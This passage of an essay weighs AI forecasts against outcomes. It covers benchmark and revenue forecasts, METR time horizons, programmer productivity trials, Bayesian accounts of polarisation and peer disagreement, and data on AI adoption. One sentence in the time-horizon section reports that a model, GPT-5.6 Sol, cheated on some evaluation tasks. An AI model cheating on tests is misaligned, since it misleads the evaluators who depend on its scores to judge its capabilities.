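| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were almost exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3's release and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, and the combined median was closer than either.

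Half the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They tended to forecast higher test scores, but did about as well as those who expected such machines later. The later group scored slightly better, by a margin that would arise about 39% of the time if there were no real difference. Because 90% of all respondents expected the machines by 2040, the comparison is mostly between people who expected them very soon and people who expected them fairly soon, and we can learn little from it about anyone who shares Acemoglu's view.

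The forecasts outside the tests were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given about $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

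Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. On revenue, only 58% did. The forecasters were therefore overconfident about AI's commercial success, although one question in one year is limited evidence of how well calibrated they are.

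### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts use METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR gives an AI system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

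odds of success = (time horizon / task length)^b

The exponent b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so the horizon is called the 50% time horizon. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 1. On one-hour tasks its odds of success are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The choice between 50% and 80% can therefore change the reported horizon severalfold.

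A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and an AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so the horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do half of every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human times come from skilled people new to the task, who would be slower than someone already familiar with the project.

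In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. This already exceeded the public's median forecast, and a further 10% rise in the more than seven months left in the year would match the experts'.

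METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. The working-week figure has no stated success rate, so it can't be compared directly with forecasts made for an 80% success rate. But if the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos's level in May, it would have reached nearly 11 hours by 20 November. Naam (2026) cites another extrapolation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on a range of tests, that gives 26.7 hours for 1 September.

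Both numbers are extrapolations, and METR changed its tasks between May and November, but they are so far above 3.5 hours that LEAP's medians were almost certainly too low. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both extrapolations put it above eight hours by November 2026.

Forecasters with good records also made this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 forecasters for 2025 and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If the "working week" in METR's November update refers to the 50% horizon, that horizon is about 40 hours and on course for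 around 50 by the end of December. Her first forecast would then be about half the actual figure, and her second at least double it.

Forecasters have made similar errors about a version of the measure in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that models would reach seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

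AI progress has also sometimes been slower than expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and having thought they might mean 50% time horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, but the large jump didn't come until later.

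The measure is also becoming less reliable. In June 2026 METR couldn't settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the possible values as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those attempts are left out and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

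### When programmers expected too much

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how much AI helped 16 experienced programmers who maintain open-source software. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own work, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%.

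For a task that would take an hour without AI, the 16 programmers expected to need 46 minutes with it and needed about 71. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Finishing the work didn't correct their estimate, probably because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken them without AI. The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgment. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, and such a small group, working on code they already knew well, may not resemble programmers elsewhere.

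In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. The missing people and tasks were probably those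 AI would have helped most, so the true saving was probably larger.

The programmers' original forecast of a 24% saving was clearly wrong for the tools they had in early 2025. But it lies within the later interval for returning programmers, so it may have been right for the tools they had by the end of the year.

In November 2026 METR tried a study design in which nobody had to work without AI. It gave each person one of two models and eight hours to make a program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Comparing two models on one task can show that AI help is improving, but not how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

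### Do forecasters underestimate capability and overestimate usefulness?

The scored cases are mixed on whether forecasters expect too little of what AI can do and too much of how useful it will be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar claim, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports Patel, with revenue as a possible exception.

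| Forecast | About | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Capability | Too low on all four measures |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Capability | Too low on two tests, too high on one, close on two |
| Time horizons, 2026 | Capability | Too low |
| Programmers' own speed, early 2025 | Usefulness | Too high |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Usefulness | Too low |

Two cases support the first half of the summary, and one is roughly neutral. Counting every wrong forecast separately would make the support look much stronger than it is, because the tournament's four measures rose together, and LEAP's panel and Cotra were both surprised by the same models on the same scale.

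The second half, that forecasters overestimate AI's usefulness, rests on one trial with 16 people, who were judging their own work and not the future of the technology. The revenue forecast points the other way, since customers paid twice as much as forecasters expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because firms may pay for AI that they hope will help and later find that it doesn't. But underestimating revenue hardly suggests that forecasters overestimate usefulness.

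Data from inside AI companies give the second half some indirect support. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models. Naam finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as either company's figure.

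These ratios show how badly someone would overestimate AI by assuming that a system with an eight-hour horizon can take over a day of ordinary work, an assumption METR warns against. They don't show that the forecasts were wrong on their own terms, because *AI 2027* was extending a trend in test performance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's own staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Even on that work, the best models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

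A proper test would need the same people to forecast capability and use at the same time. If they made 20 forecasts of each kind and the summary were true, results should exceed the median forecast on most capability questions and fall short of it on most questions about use. Fifteen out of 20 in the expected direction would be good evidence, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time. Ten out of 20 would count against the summary. The questions would have to cover unrelated outcomes, because 20 tests whose scores all rise with each new model would again provide little more evidence than one test.

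LEAP's forecasts of AI use will provide part of this evidence. Only a quarter of its experts expected people to use generative AI in at least 30% of American working hours in 2030. If the share is above 30%, most of them will have underestimated use as well as capability.

### What short-run scores can say about 2040

A one-year forecast is a weak test of a theory about the next 14 years. Suppose one person expects time horizons to double every six months and another expects them to double every seven. The first expects a fourfold rise after a year and the second a 3.3-fold rise, a difference METR could hardly detect with its present tasks. If both trends somehow lasted for 14 years, the first person's figure would be 16 times as large as the second's.

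Scores tell us more about a long-range forecast when it depends on a claim that can already be checked. Anyone who expected AI to matter little by 2040 because they thought language models would never manage difficult mathematics should have changed their mind by now. Someone who expects little impact because hospitals and law firms are slow to reorganise has no such reason to, since neither Olympiad medals nor time horizons measure how quickly organisations change. The revenue error is more relevant to this second view, although spending on AI can grow much faster than organisations change how they work.

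The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would barely help decide whose forecasts for 2040 to trust.

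## Why the same evidence can move careful people apart

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities for each outcome in advance, so anyone can work out how far a result should shift trust from one group to the other. Most news about AI comes without such probabilities. People have to judge for themselves how likely the news would be if AI were going to transform society and how likely it would be if AI weren't, and two careful people can judge this differently.

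### One event, two likelihood ratios

The earlier calculation about the late train was an application of Bayes's rule, which in terms of odds is:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before

Suppose Nadia and Tom each give a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that AI will reach level 9 of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. They then see AI prove a famous theorem while national productivity barely moves. Nadia expects even a great technology to take a decade or so to show up in the statistics, so she uses a likelihood ratio of 2 for the two facts together. Tom thinks a great technology would have shown up sooner, so he uses 0.4. Nadia's odds rise to 6 to 7, about 46%, while Tom's fall to 1.2 to 7, about 15%.

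They could agree on nearly everything else. Suppose both think the proof is two and a half times as likely if AI is on course for level 9 as it is if AI is off course. Suppose both are also sure that productivity would be flat by now if AI is off course. If AI is on course, they expect flat productivity only if the gains come late. Nadia thinks there is an 80% chance of late gains, and Tom thinks there is a 16% chance.

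| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 30% |
| After the proof (ratio 2.5) | 52% | 52% |
| Ratio for flat productivity | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| After both | 46% | 15% |

If Tom adopted Nadia's 80% and changed nothing else, he would also end at 46%. They would do better to discuss how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and whether AI is likely to be quicker, than to argue about the theorem, which they already agree on.

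More years of flat productivity wouldn't soon resolve their disagreement. After the first flat year, both accept that if AI is on course for level 9, its gains must be coming late. Both then expect another flat year whether or not AI is on course, so they keep disagreeing until the delay Nadia predicted has passed.

### Experiments on polarisation

Neither Nadia nor Tom has made a mistake. Psychologists have often treated this kind of divergence as a sign of bias, largely because of one experiment. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

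Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher for quality than the other study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. After reading both, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile to it.

After reading only a short summary of a study, students on both sides reported moving toward its finding. They moved apart once they had read the details, the criticisms and the replies, which left both sides firmer in their original view, whatever the study had found.

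Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. They found the same pattern, with reported shifts nearly twice as large, but they don't think it shows what Lord and his colleagues took it to show. One problem is that the students estimated how much their own views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the later replications that compared people's views before and after found polarisation. The polarisation that Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) observed in a set of four studies was in the changes people reported.

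The other problem is that every student saw the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly gave nearly 700 people different combinations of studies. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about as much. Neither kind of study backfired, even among people with extreme views.

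A few people may still polarise when the average person doesn't. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent. They distinguished it from a neutral person settling on a moderate position, which can look similar in the totals.

People reliably rate evidence more highly when it supports their views, but there is little sign that seeing the same facts pushes most of them further apart. In the 2023 debate about AI risk, for example, the two sides ended slightly closer together than they began. The more common puzzle with AI is why evidence changes people's views so little.

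### Different background beliefs

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when people who follow Bayes's rule can diverge. It considers two people who agree on how probable the evidence would be in every possible situation and differ only in how likely they think each situation is. Both must move in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, but they can move in opposite directions if something else affects it too.

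Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two people look at the board and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. The length of the delay plays the same role in Nadia and Tom's case as the colour of Smith's pieces does here.

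Jern and colleagues also showed how the students of 1979 might have polarised without bias. A supporter of the death penalty might be 80% sure that it deters murder but think there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. She might also assume that nine studies in ten get the right answer if the expert consensus is correct, but that researchers' biases make studies equally likely to come out either way if it is wrong.

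She now reads one study on each side. Two studies will conflict 50% of the time if the expert consensus is wrong, but only 18% if it is right, so the conflict makes her more confident that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they disagree with her, her confidence in her own view also rises, from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the opposite beliefs goes from 20% to about 12% confidence in her view. Someone who thinks most economists or the AI industry are wrong about AI could react the same way to conflicting studies of its effects.

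Such models can make almost any reaction look rational if they assume a convenient background belief. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students actually held these beliefs. To test the idea, they gave 417 people the background information in an invented medical case with two conflicting test results. Of the participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain of their diagnosis when the model predicted that they should, compared with 22% in a control group. Among participants who didn't have to choose, the most common reaction was to become less certain, which the model didn't predict. Jern and colleagues call these results "qualified support".

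One way to guard against a convenient assumption is to test it on other cases. Tom's belief that great technologies have visible effects quickly would have led him to underrate electricity in 1900, when it still drove very little factory machinery. He may have a good reason to think AI's effects will appear faster, but he needs to explain it.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) proves that people can also move apart on several questions at once. Its example is about economic and immigration policy, but the questions could just as easily be whether AI will become able to do most jobs and whether firms will adopt it quickly.

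| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Only the capability | 25% | 25% |
| Only fast adoption | 25% | 25% |
| Both happen | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The sceptic gives each development a 37.5% chance, and the enthusiast gives each 62.5%. Then they learn that either both developments will happen or neither will. This rules out the middle rows without favouring the first row or the last. The sceptic's probability for each development falls to 25% and the enthusiast's rises to 75%, so they disagree more after learning something true about how AI works.

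*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that even perfectly rational people with an endless supply of shared evidence may never agree. They can be sure of converging on the truth only if the evidence eventually distinguishes it from every alternative. In its early years, a technology whose effects will be large but slow to arrive looks much like one whose effects will never be large.

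### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

Two people can also read the same studies and come away with different evidence. People in polarisation experiments usually spend more time on the unwelcome study, and the flaws they find in it are often real. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly distinguishes them from dogmatists, who reason that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading and so ignore it. Dogmatism is unreasonable because it makes a person's opinion depend on which study they happened to read first.

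An AI enthusiast who reads about METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, may notice that it tested only 16 people, who already knew the code well. A sceptic who reads that AI speeds up office writing may notice that the tasks were short and easy to mark. Both criticisms are fair, but each reader has looked for flaws in the unwelcome study and hardly examined the other.

People's expectations also affect which explanations they look for. Suppose a company buys an AI system and then cuts its staff. Someone who already expects AI to replace workers will probably accept the AI system as the reason. Someone who doubts it will look for another cause, and may discover that the company had just lost its largest customer. Kelly argues that how strongly a fact supports an explanation depends on which alternatives a person knows about. If so, these two people can reasonably draw different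 conclusions from the same staff cuts.

This defence works only for people who don't know they are scrutinising the evidence unevenly. Anyone who examines only one of two studies closely should expect to find flaws only in that one, and should suspect that the other has flaws too. Kelly accepts this, and says that people who know about the habit, including attentive readers of his paper, should be less confident in the beliefs it has protected.

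### Ambiguous evidence

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks it can be rational to keep the habit even after learning about it. His paper *Rational Polarization* starts from the fact that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. A student who chooses a liberal university can expect to become more liberal. Someone who takes a job at an AI company might expect to become more impressed by AI.

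Under standard Bayesian reasoning, if you expect that learning more will make you more confident, you should already be more confident. The same rule holds in Jern's models, so they can explain why two people diverge after a particular piece of evidence, but not how a rational person could predict which way their own view will drift.

Dorst explains this by arguing that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that even a rational person can't be sure how to respond to it. In his example, a player has seven seconds to find a word that fits a string of letters with gaps, and a coin toss decides whether there is one. A player who finds a word knows there is one, but a player who doesn't may wonder whether there is none or whether she has missed an obvious one.

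The table shows how confident a player should be that a word exists if she finds half of the words that are there.

| What happens | How often | Standard view | Dorst's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| She misses the word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard view, a player who finds no word should adjust her confidence that the string contains one in the same way whether or not it does. Dorst thinks a string that contains a word gives subtle hints of it, which should raise her confidence even though she can't be sure she has noticed them. So a player who starts at 50% should expect to end at 58%, even though her confidence is never less accurate than on the standard view.

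In an experiment, Dorst gave one group solvable word puzzles when a coin landed heads and another group solvable word puzzles when it landed tails. The first group's average confidence in heads ended at 57.7%, and the second's at 36.3%. The groups diverged much less when the evidence was marbles drawn from urns, which was easier to interpret. Looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word in these puzzles, because finding one settles whether it exists, while failing to find one leaves you unsure.

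In the model, a confidence of 2/3 is correct only when there is a word, so a player who could tell that 2/3 was correct would know that there was one. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine a similar problem about people who are unsure what they themselves believe. If such people reliably act on their beliefs, they can learn what they believe from what they do, and a predictable drift can last only if their beliefs are inconsistent. If they don't reliably act on their beliefs, the drift can last, but it is unclear whether such people count as rational.

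*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, gives the orthodox answer. Someone who had decided beforehand how likely every observation was would face no ambiguity, so a predictable drift in their beliefs is a sign that their reasoning has fallen short somewhere.

Even if Dorst is right, his argument doesn't make the resulting confidence trustworthy. His step from a small drift to a large one assumes that people forget the details of earlier evidence, and he admits that some readers will reject it. Someone who is now at 50%, and can predict being 90% sure in five years, must also expect that later confidence to be wrong almost half the time. A new employee of an AI company who expects to become a believer has a reason to write down today's forecast and the arguments for it.

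### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't agree to disagree about the probability of an event if they start with the same prior over all the possibilities, update it by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two probabilities must be equal, even if each person has private evidence that they never reveal.

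A small game shows how this can happen. A computer picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and two players estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Mia learns only whether the number is above 2, and Leo learns only whether it is 4. The computer picks 1.

Mia knows that the number is 1 or 2, so she says 50%. She would also have said 50% if she knew it was 3 or 4, so Leo learns nothing from her answer. He knows it is 1, 2 or 3, and says one third. This tells Mia that the number isn't 4. If she had known it was 3 or 4, she would now say 0%, but she says 50% again. From this Leo learns that the number must be 1 or 2, and he moves to 50% as well. They now agree, though neither has told the other what they saw.

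Of the conditions for agreement, the AI debate comes closest to meeting the one that requires people to know each other's estimates. Members of LEAP can compare their answers with everyone else's, and the participants in the 2023 debate spent weeks discussing theirs. But people whose answers change greatly with the wording of a question may not have a settled estimate for others to know.

The assumption of a common prior clearly fails, because people who choose different reference classes for AI start with different probabilities. Sharing one prior isn't enough, since the theorem requires people to share all their priors. Nadia and Tom both began at 30% for level 9, but they had different priors about delay.

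The condition that each side knows the other is reasoning correctly isn't met either. Leo can work out from Mia's 50% what she must have seen because he trusts her arithmetic. But most of the sceptics in the 2023 debate treated the opinions of leading AI safety researchers as almost no evidence about the world.

The theorem therefore narrows the possible reasons for a disagreement that continues after both sides have compared forecasts. They may have started with different priors, they may distrust each other's reasoning, or at least one of them may be reasoning badly. The theorem doesn't prove that anyone in the AI debate is irrational.

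### When an equally informed person disagrees

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* explains that Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and David Christensen think you should moderate your view when a peer disagrees, because the disagreement is evidence that your grounds are inadequate. In the usual example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Before they check, neither has any reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

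Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects to the rule that peers who disagree should always split the difference. Suppose two people are 90% and 70% sure of something because of the same hopeless argument. Under the rule, both should be 80% sure, and this would count as reasonable even though they have no good evidence. The rule also makes no distinction between a person who assessed the evidence well and one who assessed it badly. Kelly thinks the right response depends on everything both people know, including the original evidence and the fact that they disagree.

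Kelly is probably right that splitting the difference can't make a bad argument good. But his view is hard to follow during a dispute, because someone who has misjudged the evidence usually feels as sure as someone who hasn't.

The two views both advise a person who is nearly certain about AI to become less certain. Suppose someone is 99% sure that AI will matter no more than the internet by 2040, and meets an equally informed person who puts it at 30%. Splitting the difference would take her to about 65%. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other person has read the evidence correctly, and would accept 30% in that case, she should still drop to about 92%. To stay above 98%, she has to put that chance below about one in 70.

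The same arithmetic applies to someone who is 99% sure that AI will matter far more than the internet. It has much less effect on someone in the middle, who has peers on both sides.

Either person could try to justify staying confident by denying that the other is a peer. An AI researcher might say that economists don't understand the technology, and an economist might say that AI researchers don't understand how firms change. Both may be right, but then each lacks something the other knows, so neither has a good basis for being 99% sure.

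Taking the median improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, which gives some practical support for moderation. That support is weaker if most people have learned about AI from the same sources.

### Motives and incentives

Having a stake in whether AI succeeds can distort a person's judgment, but it is different from making an error of reasoning. People often explain disagreement about AI by pointing to the other side's stake. An employee of an AI company may own shares in it, and a well-known sceptic may have a reputation or a book that depends on AI disappointing. Someone with a large stake can still reason well, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI had helped them although they had no obvious reason to want it to look useful.

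Kelly's example is the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find something wrong with arguments that people have no free will. If this wish made him exaggerate a small weakness, his conclusion was unjustified. But if it led him to a real flaw, his objection was as good as the same objection from someone who hoped the arguments were right.

A speaker's motives therefore matter more when others can't check the claim. When the head of an AI company predicts that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, listeners mostly have to rely on the speaker's judgment, so it makes sense to ask what might have influenced it. But if the company publishes a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check whether it is correct without considering the company's financial interests.

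Interests also affect which results people hear about. Kelly imagines a friend who passes on every unflattering story about a man called Leopold and none of the flattering ones. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn that your friend has been selecting the stories. After that, even if every story is true, you have to allow for the ones you didn't hear.

Suppose a company tests an AI product that has an 80% chance of doing well in a trial if it is useful and a 10% chance if it is useless. One success is eight times as likely if the product is useful, so it should raise someone's confidence that the product is useful from 30% to 77%. But if the company ran ten trials and published only the best, a useless product would have a 65% chance of at least one success, and a useful one would be almost certain to have one. The published success is then only about 1.5 times as likely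 if the product is useful, and the same person's confidence should rise only from 30% to 40%.

A critic who searches ten trials for one failure creates the same problem in reverse. In both cases, readers who know about the motive have good reason to ask for the other nine results. Once those are public, readers can judge the product by all ten trials without guessing how much the motive influenced the choice of result.

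## Evidence from AI in use and the ways it is read

Nadia and Tom had to weigh a famous theorem against flat productivity. The real evidence at the end of 2026 is similar, except that American productivity is growing at a respectable rate and economists disagree about why. Both people who expect AI to have a very large effect and people who expect a gradual one can find support in this evidence.

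### Difficult proofs and simple mistakes

In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite both advances and ask why such capable models still fail at things most people find easy.

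Their test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. On that measure the five averaged 86%. The table shows two of these five models and two versions of Anthropic's Fable.

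| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Someone who expects gradual change will point out that most work consists of many steps. If each of 50 steps goes right 97% of the time, all 50 go right only 22% of the time, so a person has to check the result. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can do the checking. An AI that finds a proof on one attempt in 20 has a 99% chance of finding one in 100 attempts, and the failed attempts do little harm. On this view, the proofs are weak evidence about how AI will perform in work where mistakes are harmful and hard to spot.

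Someone who expects a very large effect will look at how fast the scores in the last column are rising, with Fable's up 24 percentage points from one version to the next. The questions also make the models look worse than they are on ordinary simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that earlier models had sometimes got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which matters less for work done in text. People make mistakes too, getting 91% of the original questions right even after the researchers had dropped any that fewer than three people in four could answer. Nobody asked these people to repeat their answers, so we don't know how they would have done on the stricter measure.

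More test scores probably won't resolve this. A better sign would be whether firms keep people to check AI's work. If reliability is improving as fast as the table suggests, firms should be able to stop checking in one field after another without more mistakes reaching their customers.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The bureau then broadened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. It stayed between 17% and 20% until early May (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) and had reached 25% by December (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches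 the layoff math*, 2026). Six months earlier, firms had predicted about 23%, slightly underestimating their own adoption.

Surveys of workers give much higher figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that used AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right, because a few large firms can employ most of the workers. If a town has nine shops with two workers each and a hospital with 500, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of employers use AI but 97% of workers have an employer that does.

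Counts of AI users can also include people who rarely use it. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% used it daily. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Measured gains were smaller than the gains executives thought they had made, a gap also seen among the programmers in METR's first trial.

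Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern of many people trying AI and few firms reorganising around it. But shallow use also leaves a lot of room for growth. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, says in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. He says most have barely started, and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. Furman thinks productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving, because firms use only a small part of what the models can already do.

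AI Frontiers suggests watching sectors such as health care, where licensing and legal liability slow adoption. If AI spreads there nearly as fast as it has in computing and publishing, where more than 60% of firms use it, institutions are a weaker obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If it stalls there for years while the models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right.

### How much more software programmers produce

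Programmers use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, so its effects should appear early in their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are sets of changes a programmer proposes to add to shared code. The average developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target.

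Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while these coworkers go from 20 to 22, her output has risen by 50% and theirs by 10%. The increase attributed to AI is then about 36% (1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36). Using this method, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026.

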